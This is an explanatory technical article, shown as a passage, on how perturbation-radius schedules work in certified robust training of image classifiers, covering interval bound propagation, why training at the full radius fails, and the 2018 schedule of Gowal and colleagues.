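# Perturbation-radius schedules in certified robust training

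## What certified training minimises, and where the radius enters

Certified robust training trains neural networks, mostly image classifiers, so that a computer can prove that small changes to an input leave the answer unchanged. A number called the perturbation radius, written ε, limits the size of these changes. Most of these methods start with ε at zero, where the task is ordinary classification, and increase it over thousands of training steps. The rule for increasing it is the perturbation-radius schedule. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* that their networks for handwritten digits did not train at all without a schedule.

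Proofs are needed because of adversarial perturbations, which are tiny pixel changes chosen to make a classifier fail. A classifier can label a photograph correctly and then mislabel an altered copy that looks identical to a person. Defining protection against such changes requires specifying which ones count. The usual choice is the ℓ∞ region, which contains every image whose pixel values each differ from the original by at most a small amount ε. In symbols, ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where δ is the list of pixel changes and ‖δ‖∞ is the largest of them in absolute size. An attacker may change every pixel at once within this limit.

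Researchers measure ε on pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the common radii are 2/255 and 8/255, or two and eight steps of an 8-bit pixel value. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they range from 0.1 to 0.4, enough to turn a black pixel visibly grey. The target radius is the one at which the finished network must be robust. The training radius is the value of ε in the loss at a given step, and a schedule sets the training radius for each step.

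### Attacks and certificates

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the training problem the form that work on certified training took over:

minimise over θ the average, over training pairs (x, y), of: max L(θ, x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here θ is the network's weights, x is an image, y is its correct label, and L is the loss, which is large when the network scores the correct label poorly. The inner maximum is the highest loss anywhere in the region around x. Training is the outer minimisation, which adjusts θ to reduce that worst-case loss. If the inner maximum is small enough, no attack inside the region can succeed, because the loss is no larger at any other point there.

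Computing the inner maximum is the hard part. The loss has many local peaks as a function of the pixels, and finding the exact range of a network's output over the region is NP-complete, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) point out in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*. In practice, exact methods can need time exponential in the size of the network. Training methods therefore replace the maximum with a value that is easier to compute, which can be below or above the true one.

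Adversarial training replaces the worst-case loss with a lower bound. It attacks each training image and trains on the perturbed image that results. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from a random point in the permitted region around the image. It moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls back any pixel that has left the region, and repeats. The result is always a permitted image, so the true maximum loss is at least as high as the loss PGD reaches. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better.

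That is decent evidence about gradient attacks, but the network may still misclassify points that gradients do not lead to. Gowal and colleagues give an example with an MNIST image of an eight, where 200 PGD steps with 10 random restarts at ε = 0.1 found nothing that changed the network's answer. An exact solver found a permitted image that the network labels a two. This image was in a corner of the permitted region. PGD's fixed-size steps bounced between the edges without reaching it, and over much of the region the gradient pointed in other directions.

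Certified training uses a substitute that lies above. It computes a number that the worst loss provably cannot exceed, and adjusts the weights to bring that number down. The three quantities stand in a fixed order:

loss at the attack's point ≤ true worst loss ≤ certified bound

Lowering the certified bound on the right limits the true worst-case loss in the middle, whereas lowering the left-hand term does not. However, the certified bound may be far above the true worst-case loss, in which case training changes the weights to rule out failures that no permitted image could cause.

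### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) takes the least compute of any certified bounding method in common use. It replaces the image with a box, which has a lower and an upper limit for every pixel, and passes the box through the network one layer at a time. Gowal and colleagues describe each box by its centre μ and its half-width r. At the input, μ is the image and every entry of r equals ε.

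A linear layer, which includes convolutions, multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds an offset b. The box changes as follows:

new μ = Wμ + b

new r = |W| r

Here |W| is the matrix of absolute values of the entries of W. The centre is transformed exactly as an ordinary input would be. The half-widths only add up, because the calculation takes each input at the worst-case end of its interval. The new limits are μ − r and μ + r.

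A ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and passes positive ones through. It never reverses the order of two numbers, so applying it to an interval's two limits gives correct new limits. An interval that lies wholly below zero shrinks to zero, so the neuron is inactive throughout the region and adds no width to later layers. An interval that straddles zero keeps its positive part, and the neuron is unstable because whether it is on or off depends on the perturbation.

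After the last layer, IBP has a lower and an upper limit on each class's logit, the raw score the network uses to pick its answer. It builds worst-case logits by setting the correct class to its lower limit and every other class to its upper limit. If the correct class still has the highest logit, the network provably gives the right answer throughout the region. Gowal and colleagues get a tighter bound by merging the final linear layer with the subtraction of one class's logit from another's, so that IBP bounds the difference directly instead of bounding each logit separately.

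For training, the worst-case logits go into cross-entropy, the ordinary classification loss. With logits z and correct class y, cross-entropy is ln(1 + Σ exp(zᵢ − z_y)), summed over the wrong classes i. The full training loss mixes a clean term and a worst-case term:

L = κ · (cross-entropy of the ordinary logits) + (1 − κ) · (cross-entropy of the worst-case logits at radius ε)

The weight κ lies between 0 and 1. All of this takes about two extra passes through the network. On a small MNIST model, Gowal and colleagues timed a pass over the training set at 1.5 seconds for standard training, 3.5 seconds for IBP and 8.5 seconds for adversarial training. Another certified method, which uses linear bounds that are often tighter than interval bounds, took two minutes.

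When ε is zero, the input half-widths are zero and multiplying them by |W| keeps them zero, so every interval in the network is a single point. The worst-case logits then equal the ordinary logits, and L is the standard classification loss for any value of κ. As ε increases, the boxes widen and each contains the one from any smaller radius, so for fixed weights the worst-case term never decreases. It also changes continuously, because every operation in the chain is continuous. Increasing the radius therefore moves the objective gradually from a problem that standard training already solves well to the one that certified training has to solve.

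### A worked example with two neurons

Take a network with two inputs, two ReLU neurons and two classes. The neurons receive

h₁ = x₁ − x₂ and h₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 0.5

and the margin, the correct class's score minus the other's, is

m = 2·ReLU(h₁) + ReLU(h₂) − 0.5

The answer is right whenever m is positive. For the input (0.6, 0.4), h₁ is 0.2, h₂ is 0.5 and m is 0.4.

At ε = 0.05, x₁ can range from 0.55 to 0.65 and x₂ from 0.35 to 0.45. Each neuron adds or subtracts two inputs, so its half-width is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1. The lowest h₁ is then 0.1 and the lowest h₂ is 0.4. The lower bound on the margin is 2(0.1) + 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.1, which is positive, so IBP certifies the input. At ε = 0.08, the same steps give 2(0.04) + 0.34 − 0.5 = −0.08, so IBP cannot certify the input. With two classes, the cross-entropy is ln(1 + exp(−m)), where m is the margin, so a lower bound on the margin gives an upper bound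 on the loss.

| ε | h₁ ranges over | h₂ ranges over | IBP lower bound on m | True worst m | Loss from IBP | True worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.36 | 0.34 to 0.66 | −0.08 | 0.08 | 0.73 | 0.65 |

The network is in fact safe at radius 0.08. Its worst permitted input is (0.52, 0.48), where the margin is still +0.08. IBP fails to prove this because it minimises the two neurons separately. The lowest h₁ needs x₂ at the top of its range, and the lowest h₂ needs x₂ at the bottom. No single input does both, but IBP reduces each neuron to an interval and so loses the information that they share an input.

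In this example, the IBP bound is 0.4 − 6ε and the true worst margin is 0.4 − 4ε, for any ε up to 0.1. IBP therefore stops certifying at about 0.067, although the network stays robust until 0.1. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) proves that, in a purely linear network, the exact half-width of the output comes from multiplying the weight matrices and then taking absolute values, whereas IBP takes the absolute values of each matrix before multiplying. The result applies here because both neurons stay active up to ε = 0.1, so the network is linear over that range. The exact calculation gives the two inputs coefficients of 3 and −1, whose absolute values add to the slope of 4. IBP gives 3 and 3, which add to 6.

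A weight update can improve the bound 0.4 − 6ε by raising the 0.4 (classifying the clean image with more confidence) or by lowering the 6 (shrinking the absolute weights along the paths from input to output). At ε = 0, only the first change affects the loss. The second matters more as ε grows, and in a deep network with untrained weights it can outweigh the first, which is why training at the full radius from the start fails.

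### Three error rates

A certified network can be evaluated by three error rates. Standard error is the share of unperturbed test examples that the network classifies wrongly. Attack error is the share that it classifies wrongly either without perturbation or under a given attack. Verified error is the share for which a given verifier could not prove the classification correct throughout the perturbation region. When attack error and verified error are measured at the same radius, the true share of vulnerable examples lies between them. Some papers instead report accuracies, which are 100% minus these errors.

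Verified error depends on both the network and the verifier. Gowal and colleagues checked their IBP-trained CIFAR-10 networks both with interval bounds alone and with an exact solver based on mixed-integer programming. They limited the solver to ten minutes per image. If it ran out of time, they used a looser method, and they counted the image as vulnerable if that also failed to verify it.

| Radius | Standard error | PGD attack error | Verified error, solver | Verified error, intervals only |
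|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 29.84% | 45.09% | 49.98% | 55.88% |
| 8/255 | 50.51% | 65.23% | 67.96% | 68.44% |

Switching verifiers without changing the network changes the result by almost six percentage points at 2/255, but hardly at all at 8/255. The gaps are far larger when the verifier does not suit the training method. Zhang and colleagues verified an MNIST network trained with IBP at ε = 0.4 using three methods. Interval bounds gave a verified error of 16.76%. CROWN, a method based on linear bounds that is typically much tighter, gave 99.57%, and another linear method gave 99.98%. Training had shaped the weights to make interval bounds in particular tight.

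Adversarially trained networks can withstand attacks yet be hard to certify. In *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), a PGD-trained MNIST network withstood attack on 98.97% of test images at ε = 0.1. The verifier, allowed 1,000 seconds per image, could not certify any of the first ten, and the table lists the network's certified accuracy as roughly zero. The IBP-trained network in the same table withstood attack on slightly fewer images, 98.27%, but the verifier certified 98.26%. The PGD-trained network may well be the more robust of the two, but nobody can currently prove it, and its near-zero certified accuracy does not prove that it is fragile. Comparisons of verified error between papers therefore mean little unless the verifier and its time limit match.

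### The stages of a schedule

In machine learning, a curriculum is a training plan that presents easier material before harder material. Gowal and colleagues use the word for their schedule, which keeps the images the same and increases the difficulty by enlarging the region around each one.

A full schedule has three stages. In the clean phase, which some schedules omit, ε stays at zero and the network trains as an ordinary classifier. In the ramp, ε grows from zero to its final value. In the full-radius phase, ε stays at that value while training continues. The final value is often the target radius, though some schedules end slightly above it.

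Papers name the training phases differently, and "warm-up" causes the most confusion. Gowal and colleagues use it for the clean phase and call the growth of ε "ramp-up". In *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) use it for both phases together. In CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues use it only for the growth of ε, and they call the full-radius phase "fine-tuning", which elsewhere usually means adapting a trained model to a new task. These differences matter when copying settings from one paper to another. For example, Shi and colleagues write one of their CIFAR-10 schedules as 1+80+79 epochs (passes over the training images). Its warm-up lasts 81 epochs by their definition, 80 by CTBENCH's and one by Gowal and colleagues'.

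## Why training at the full radius from the start fails

Gowal and colleagues tested each part of their method by removing it and retraining on MNIST at ε = 0.4, a radius they chose to push interval bounds to their limit. They used networks of three sizes and ten training runs per setting. Their full method, which includes a schedule for ε, reached a median verified error of 24.94% on the smallest network and 16.33% on the largest. Without the schedule, networks of all three sizes failed to train. The best one classified only 11.35% of the test images correctly, and Gowal and colleagues left these runs out of their results table.

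The MNIST test set has 10,000 images, and 1,135 of them show the digit one, so a network that predicts "one" for every image scores exactly 11.35%. One is also the most common digit in the training set, which makes it the best constant prediction. Gowal and colleagues do not report what the failed networks predicted, so it is an inference that they always predicted "one", but such an exact match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

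Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, observed a similar collapse in networks with a single hidden layer, which they trained to tell twos from fives with ε fixed throughout. At the larger radii they tried, the training error stayed close to 50%, about the same as random guessing. The failure can therefore occur in shallow networks, although depth makes it worse.

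### Why a constant answer is hard to leave

If the weights in a network's last layer are all zero, its output depends only on the biases and is the same for every input. The output intervals then have zero width at any radius, so the network is perfectly robust but cannot tell classes apart. A case with two classes and one feature shows when gradient descent can leave this state.

Hold the earlier layers fixed. Let the label y be +1 or −1, equally often, and let the last layer multiply one feature by a weight w. For each image, the feature's interval has a centre μ and a half-width r, which is the same for all images to keep things simple. The IBP lower bound on the margin is

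m = y·w·μ − |w|·r

At w = 0, m is zero for every image and the loss, ln(1 + exp(−m)), is about 0.69. Now give w a small positive value. The loss has a slope of −1/2 at m = 0, so the average loss changes by about

−(w/2) · (S − r)

Here S is the average of y·μ, which is half the distance between the two classes' average feature values. The class with the higher average is labeled +1, so S is positive and a negative w always raises the loss. The loss can fall only if the half-width r is smaller than S, so that the intervals around the two class averages do not overlap. For example, if the averages are 0.6 and 0.4, S is 0.1, so training can lower the loss by using the feature when r is 0.02, but any use of the feature raises the loss when r is 0.3.

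The loss is convex in w, so when r exceeds S, the constant answer has the lowest loss achievable with this feature. With several features, the same test applies to each one. The earlier layers cannot improve the features because their gradient passes through w, which is zero. Adding the clean loss with a weight of κ = 1/2 helps only a little, changing the condition for escape to r < 2S.

At ε = 0 every half-width is zero, so any feature whose average differs between the classes passes the test. Ordinary training then moves away from the constant answer instead of settling there. Whether training can also escape it at the target radius depends on how wide an untrained network's intervals are.

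### How intervals explode in an untrained network

The intervals are very wide. Shi and colleagues calculate how much the average interval grows from one layer to the next when the weights are random. They call this factor the difference gain and derive it in two steps.

In a linear layer, each neuron's output half-width is the sum of its n input half-widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. Random initial weights are independent of the input half-widths, so on average the layer multiplies the half-width by n·E|W|, where E|W| is the average absolute weight.

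The ReLU then halves the average width. Random weights are as likely to be positive as negative, so every interval is as likely to occur as its mirror image around zero. A ReLU keeps 3 of the 4 units of the interval from −1 to 3, and 1 of the 4 units of its mirror image, from −3 to 1. Together the two keep 4 units out of 8. The same holds for any interval and its mirror image, so the average loss of width is exactly one half. The result is

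difference gain = (n/2) · E|W|

A gain of 1 would keep the intervals the same width throughout the network, but the usual initialisation methods give much larger gains. For the method that Shi and colleagues call Xavier initialisation, the gain is √n/4. This corresponds to weights spread evenly between −1/√n and 1/√n. Their average absolute value is 1/(2√n), so the gain is (n/2) · 1/(2√n) = √n/4.

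The √n appears because interval widths never cancel. In an ordinary forward pass, a neuron adds n terms with random signs. Many of them offset each other, so the sum grows only like √n, and weights of size 1/√n keep it steady. An interval's half-width is a sum of n positive terms, so it grows like n, and the same weights leave it too large by a factor proportional to √n.

Shi and colleagues list the gains for a seven-layer convolutional network, CNN-7, on CIFAR-10:

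| Layer | Inputs per neuron, n | Difference gain |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution on the 3 colour channels | 27 | 1.30 |
| Convolution on 64 channels | 576 | 6.00 |
| Convolution on 128 channels | 1,152 | 8.48 |
| Fully connected layer | 32,768 | 45.25 |

The product of the four gains is about 3,000. CNN-7 actually has two layers with 576 inputs per neuron and two with 1,152, which raises the product to about 150,000. Even with a product of 3,000, a radius of 8/255, or 0.031, becomes a half-width of about 94 at the last hidden layer. Ordinary values do not grow under this initialisation, so the differences between classes are tiny by comparison. In the two-class example's terms, r is far larger than S for practically every feature.

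When training starts at the full radius, the loss contains almost no information about the images. When the bound on the margin is far below zero, cross-entropy is nearly linear in that bound. Its gradient is the sum of a term that improves the ordinary margin and a much larger term that narrows the intervals. Gradient descent therefore shrinks the weights more or less regardless of whether they help to tell the classes apart.

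A small ε prevents this because, for given weights, the output intervals shrink roughly in proportion to the radius. With an amplification of 3,000, a radius of 0.00001 gives a half-width of 0.03 at the last hidden layer, so the loss still reflects differences between classes. Ramps start this low in practice. On CIFAR-10, Gowal and colleagues raised ε evenly over 50,000 steps, about 0.0000007 per step. If the amplification stayed at 3,000, the half-width would be 0.002 after the first step and about 2 after the thousandth. The weights therefore have to start adapting early, while the classification part of the gradient can still direct their updates.

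The formula for the gain is proved for averages over random weights, and it no longer applies once training has made the weights depend on each other. It also does not account for batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's values to a steady mean and spread, so Shi and colleagues measured the widths as well. In a CNN-7 with batch normalisation, the logarithm of the ratio between the last layer's width and the input's was 16.29 in the first epoch and fell to 11.90 within the first five. If the logarithm is natural, the ratio started at about 12 million and shrank by a factor of about 80.

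They also report a comparison that tests whether the starting width matters. Kaiming initialisation, another standard method, has even larger gains than Xavier initialisation, up to 110.85 for the fully connected layer. Starting from it instead raised the verified error at 8/255 from 67.01% to 68.07%. The increase fits the explanation but is small, perhaps because these networks' 80-epoch ramp undid most of the damage from the worse start.

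Gowal and colleagues had already named the explosion of intermediate bounds as the main reason to schedule ε carefully, though they did not measure it. They also noted that IBP training leaves the first-layer filters very sparse, which suggests that it limits what a network of a given size can represent. Larger networks are therefore often preferable, but their intermediate bounds explode more.

### Neurons that switch off

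Training can also lower the certified loss by switching neurons off. An active neuron passes the full width of its interval to later layers. Pushing its input below zero removes that width and narrows every interval that depends on it, even if the neuron was useful for classification.

Shi and colleagues found that nearly all neurons are unstable at the start of training and that most later become either active or inactive. In a CNN-7 without batch normalisation, trained on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with an 80-epoch ramp, 90.57% of neurons ended up inactive and only 7.37% active. They also found that, in the same architecture, a shorter ramp left more neurons inactive than a longer one.

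A neuron's two effects on the loss help explain why ramp length matters. The neuron raises the loss by widening the intervals, which it does more as ε grows, and lowers the loss by helping to tell the classes apart, which does not depend on ε. A moderately useful neuron is therefore worth keeping at a small radius, but almost none is at the full radius when the weights are untrained. A neuron that is inactive for every training image also receives no gradient through its ReLU, so training cannot easily reactivate it when the intervals later become narrower. If this happens to a whole layer, the layer outputs only zeros and the network gives a constant answer. The failed MNIST runs may have collapsed in this way, but Gowal and colleagues do not report the states of their neurons.

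CROWN-IBP, the training method of Zhang and colleagues, provides some evidence that the interval bounds themselves cause the drift. It mixes interval bounds with tighter linear bounds during the ramp. Linear bounds are exact for both active and inactive neurons, so switching a neuron off has less advantage. Shi and colleagues found that about 19% of neurons were active after CROWN-IBP training, more than in comparable networks they trained with interval bounds and an extra penalty against the imbalance.

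It is less certain how much the inactive neurons harm the final network. Adding batch normalisation to every layer reduced the share of inactive neurons from 90.57% to 75.90% and the verified error from 69.91% to 65.58%. But batch normalisation also makes ordinary training easier, so it is unclear how much of the reduction in error came from keeping neurons active.

### A convergence proof for small radii

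Wang and colleagues proved that IBP training at a fixed radius, with no ramp, does succeed under certain conditions. Their setting is a network with one hidden layer of M ReLU neurons, and they make the following assumptions:

- There are two classes, and the loss is cross-entropy.
- The hidden weights start as independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The output weights are +1 or −1 at random, divided by √M, and never change.
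- Training follows gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps.
- All input values lie between ε and 1, no input is too close to zero, and no two training examples have points in their perturbation regions that are multiples of each other.
- The radius is small enough and M is large enough.

The theorem then guarantees, with a probability of at least 1 − p for any chosen p, that training reaches a state where interval bounds certify every training example. The upper limit on the radius has the form

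ε < C · p² λ₀² / (d^2.5 · N⁴)

Here d is the number of input values, N is the number of training examples, and C does not depend on either. The theorem as printed has N³, but the inequality in its proof gives N⁴. The theorem also contains a second limit, which is looser for any sizeable training set. To define λ₀, the proof uses a table with one row and one column per training example, whose entries measure how much a training step on one example changes the certified margin of another. λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of this table's average over random initial weights. If λ₀ is positive, the examples do not conflict enough for training to get stuck.

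The proof works if training certifies every example before the hidden weights move too far from their initial values. While the weights stay close to those values, few neurons change state, the table stays close to its starting value, and the loss falls exponentially. The time available grows in proportion to √M, because each weight in a wide network needs to move only a little. The time needed grows with the initial loss.

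In standard training, the initial loss does not depend on the width of the network, so a wide enough network always has time to reduce it. In IBP training, the bound on the initial loss has an extra term proportional to √M · d · ε. A wider network then has more time but also starts from a higher loss, and both grow at the same rate. If ε is above the limit, the proof fails at any width. Below the limit, the required width grows without bound as ε approaches it.

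The extra √M arises for the same reason as the √n in the difference gain. Weights of size 1/√M keep an ordinary sum of M terms steady because the terms partly cancel, but interval widths cannot cancel, so their weighted sum grows by a factor of √M.

The limit is far below any radius used in practice. For the task of telling twos from fives, d is 784 and N is about 11,000, so d^2.5 · N⁴ is about 3 × 10²³, and λ₀² is far too small to offset that. The condition is also only sufficient, so training may still succeed at radii above the limit.

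Wang and colleagues' experiments suggest that a barrier of this kind exists, though at much larger radii than the formula gives. At a fixed ε of 0.04, the training error was still far from zero after 70 epochs, even with 80,000 hidden neurons, the most their graphics card's memory could hold. They conjecture that λ₀ becomes very small at large radii, which would explain why extra width does not help, but they did not measure λ₀.

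The theorem shows that a sufficiently small radius is safe when training starts from random weights, which fits the practice of beginning near zero. It does not cover a radius that changes during training, so it does not show that a network trained at one radius is a good starting point for a slightly larger one, which a ramp depends on. Wang and colleagues leave schedules and deeper networks to future work.

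### What the network gains during the ramp

A ramp succeeds only if the weights change so that the full radius no longer produces enormous intervals. To keep the half-width at the last hidden layer below 1, the total amplification must fall to about 32 at ε = 8/255, and to 2.5 at ε = 0.4 on MNIST. Smaller weights reduce the amplification, but they also shrink the differences between classes. It is more useful to remove the part of the width that exists only because interval arithmetic is imprecise.

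Mao and colleagues measure this imprecision with a ratio they call tightness, which is the width of the smallest box that contains all possible outputs divided by the width that IBP computes. A tightness of 1 means that IBP is exact. In the two-neuron example of the previous section, the exact margin fell by 4 per unit of ε and the IBP bound fell by 6, so the tightness is 4/6, or about 0.67.

IBP bounds are much looser for untrained networks. For two linear layers with random normal weights and 500 neurons between them, Mao and colleagues prove that the ratio of the average exact width to the average IBP width is about 0.056, so the IBP interval is about 18 times too wide. The ratio falls with the square root of the number of hidden neurons and exponentially with depth. For six such layers, it is at most 0.056³, or about 0.0002. Multiplying all the weights by a constant does not change the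 ratio, because both widths scale by the same factor. Smaller initial weights can therefore stop the intervals from exploding, but cannot make them tighter relative to the exact intervals.

Training can increase tightness by changing the signs and relative sizes of the weights. In the two-neuron example, all the looseness comes from the second input, whose two paths to the margin have weights of opposite sign, −2 and +1. Mao and colleagues prove that IBP is exact in a network of two linear layers if and only if, for each input and output, all paths between them have the same sign.

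If such a network has d inputs, d outputs and no zero weights, only 2d − 1 of the d² signs in its overall input-output matrix can be chosen freely, or 19 out of 100 when d = 10. A network with tight intervals can therefore represent fewer functions, and Mao and colleagues use this to explain why certified networks lose so much accuracy on unperturbed images.

They also prove a link between the training loss and tightness for deep linear networks. The theorem concerns the part of the IBP loss caused by the radius, which is the loss at ε minus the loss at zero. Under the theorem's conditions, a small gradient step that reduces this part never reduces tightness. These conditions are strong, since tightness must be the same for every input-output pair and the exact widths must respond much less to changes in the weights than the IBP widths do. Because the theorem covers only this part of the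 loss, a full training step, which must also reduce the clean loss, could still make the intervals looser.

For ReLU networks the evidence is experimental. Mao and colleagues measure tightness there at very small perturbations, where no neuron changes state. On a small MNIST network trained at ε = 0.05, this differed from the exact value by at most 0.5% up to the training radius. They then compared IBP with PGD training on CIFAR-10, using a four-layer network:

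| Training method | ε | Accuracy on unperturbed images | Tightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2/255 | 81.2% | 0.001 |
| IBP | 2/255 | 63.0% | 0.803 |
| PGD | 8/255 | 69.3% | 0.007 |
| IBP | 8/255 | 42.2% | 0.977 |

The intervals are almost exact after IBP training at 8/255 but more than a hundred times too wide after PGD training. The tightening therefore comes from the interval bounds in the loss, not from robust training in general. In a separate experiment with a three-layer network, Mao and colleagues trained at many radii between 0.00001 and 0.05. Tightness rose steadily with the radius under IBP until it reached about 0.98, but barely changed under PGD.

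This experiment compares finished networks, each trained for a different radius. The results suggest that a network's bounds would tighten gradually as its training radius grows, but the experiment does not follow one network through a ramp. Gowal and colleagues examined a single network during training, on a toy problem with 13 points in the plane. They plotted the network's possible outputs for one input together with the IBP box around them. The box was far too large at the start and clearly closer to the true outputs after 200 and 800 steps.

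Training can remove only so much looseness without unacceptable trade-offs. Mao and colleagues trained networks of 3 to 13 layers with IBP at radius 2/255 and measured the share of training images that interval bounds could certify. The share rose up to seven layers and then fell, although deeper networks should be able to fit the training set better. Widening a seven-layer network kept raising the share, with diminishing returns. These results match the theory for untrained networks, in which looseness grows exponentially with depth but only with the square root of width.

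The results suggest why it matters that a network learns to classify before it is pushed to narrow its intervals. Training at the full radius also narrows the intervals, but it does so before the network has learned which features separate the classes, and the quickest way to narrow the intervals is to discard every feature. With a ramp, the network already classifies well when the pressure on the widths begins, and losing a useful feature raises the loss more than the narrower intervals reduce it. Shi and colleagues similarly describe the ramp as a computationally demanding way to find a better initialisation for training at the target radius. This explanation is still a conjecture. It fits the collapse to a constant answer, the measured widths and the rise in tightness, but no theorem yet covers a ramp, even for a network with one hidden layer.

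## Setting the radius schedule

Researchers have no theorem for choosing a schedule, so they set it by experiment. They have to choose how long to train at radius zero, the length and shape of the ramp, the final radius, how long to train at that radius, and when to lower the learning rate, which scales each weight update. Later schedules for interval training keep the basic form of the one that Gowal and colleagues published in 2018.

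### Earlier uses of a growing radius

The growing radius itself is probably a little older. Wong and Kolter trained networks with linear bounds in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (2017). They present the loss at one fixed ε in the main text and mention no ramp there. Wong, Schmidt and colleagues then extended the method to larger networks in *Scaling Provable Adversarial Defenses* (2018).

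A later comparison shows that this method came with a ramp. In *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023) trained networks with the 2018 paper's code and listed the settings, which they attribute to the method's authors. On MNIST, ε starts at 0.01 and reaches its final value after 20 of 60 epochs. On CIFAR-10, it starts at 0.001 and also takes 20 epochs. De Bartolomeis and colleagues cite both papers for the method, so it is unclear from their account which one introduced the ramp. Gowal and colleagues say they also trained this method with its authors' "schedule and learning rate". This is consistent with the method having a ramp before Gowal and colleagues used their own, although they do not say what the schedule controlled.

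These ramps start above zero and have no clean phase. The tighter bounds may make this possible. Wong and Kolter report that simple layer-by-layer bounds were typically many orders of magnitude looser than theirs. A small starting radius would therefore do less damage in an untrained network under their method than under IBP.

Shi and colleagues credit *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2018) with the first certified training using interval bounds. Gowal and colleagues say they replaced its softplus loss with cross-entropy on the worst-case logits, merged the last linear layer into the bound, and developed a curriculum for ε and κ. They list the curriculum as their own addition, so Mirman and colleagues presumably trained without one, but Gowal and colleagues never say so outright.

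The curriculum was the most important of these changes. On MNIST at ε = 0.4, every network failed to train without it. With it in place, the other two changes together lowered the median verified error from 30.09% to 24.94% on the smallest network and from 18.32% to 16.33% on the largest. Gowal and colleagues showed that interval training depends on a growing radius, started the radius at exactly zero after a clean phase, and tied it to a second schedule for the weight of the clean loss. They probably did not invent the growing radius itself.

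### The 2018 schedule

Their loss is the weighted sum introduced earlier, κ · fit + (1 − κ) · specification, where "fit" is their name for the clean term and "specification" for the worst-case term. Both ε and κ depend on p, the fraction of the ramp that training has completed:

p = (step − clean steps) / ramp steps, limited to values between 0 and 1

ε = p · (final radius)

κ = 1 − p · (1 − final κ)

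During the clean phase p is 0, so ε is 0 and κ is 1. Gowal and colleagues call the growth of ε necessary. They make a weaker claim for lowering κ slowly, that it produced networks with a better balance between ordinary and verified accuracy. They tried final κ values of 0 and 0.5 and kept the better result. They report that 0.5 worked well on all four of their datasets, which included SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and ImageNet (a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes) shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels.

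| Dataset | Clean steps | Ramp steps | Learning rate drops at | Total steps | Total epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2,000 | 10,000 | 15,000 and 25,000 | 60,000 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 50,000 | 60,000 and 90,000 | 100,000 | 3,200 |
| SVHN | 5,000 | 50,000 | 60,000 and 90,000 | 100,000 | 2,200 |
| Downscaled ImageNet | 10,000 | 100,000 | 120,000 and 180,000 | 200,000 | 160 |

The ramp takes up half of training on every dataset except MNIST, where it takes a sixth. Step counts are misleading when batch sizes differ. The CIFAR-10 ramp has five times as many steps as the MNIST ramp, but each step uses 1,600 images instead of 100. As a result, the CIFAR-10 ramp passes over the training images 1,600 times, compared with about 17 times for MNIST. Anyone who copies a schedule should also copy the batch size or convert the phases into epochs.

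On CIFAR-10 with a target radius of 8/255, Gowal and colleagues let ε grow to 8.8/255. With a final κ of 0.5, the schedule runs as follows:

| Step | p | ε | κ | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5,000 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 17,500 | 0.25 | 2.2/255 | 0.875 | 0.001 |
| 30,000 | 0.5 | 4.4/255 | 0.75 | 0.001 |
| 42,500 | 0.75 | 6.6/255 | 0.625 | 0.001 |
| 55,000 | 1 | 8.8/255 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
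| 60,000 | 1 | 8.8/255 | 0.5 | 0.0001 |
| 90,000 | 1 | 8.8/255 | 0.5 | 0.00001 |

At step 30,000, for example, training has completed 25,000 of the 50,000 ramp steps, so p is 0.5. The radius is half of 8.8/255, and κ has fallen halfway from 1 to 0.5. The radius passes the target of 8/255 at about step 50,500, so almost half of training uses a radius larger than the one at which the network will be certified.

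Lowering κ while ε grows makes the start of the ramp gentler than the linear formula suggests. For small radii, the pressure to narrow the intervals is roughly proportional to the radius times the weight of the specification term, ε · (1 − κ). Both factors are proportional to p, so their product grows like p². A tenth of the way through the ramp, the radius is 10% of its final value, but the pressure is only about 1% of its final value.

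The two-class example of the previous section gives the same picture. With a clean term of weight κ, the condition for leaving the constant answer relaxes from r < S to

r < S / (1 − κ)

At step 30,000, κ is 0.75 and the feature's half-width r can be up to 4S, where S is half the distance between the class averages. The limit falls to 2S by the end of the ramp, but by then the network has had 50,000 steps to narrow its intervals.

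### How long to train at radius zero

Published clean phases vary widely in length. Gowal and colleagues spent 3% to 5% of their training steps on the clean phase, or 160 epochs on CIFAR-10. Shi and colleagues used no clean phase on MNIST and one epoch each on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. For IBP and CROWN-IBP, De Bartolomeis and colleagues used 10 epochs on MNIST and 100 each on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet.

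A clean phase lets the network learn useful features first, and its steps are faster because training at radius zero needs no bounds. Shi and colleagues found that, on one graphics card, a clean epoch of their seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 took 30.0 seconds, while an epoch of IBP took 54.8 seconds.

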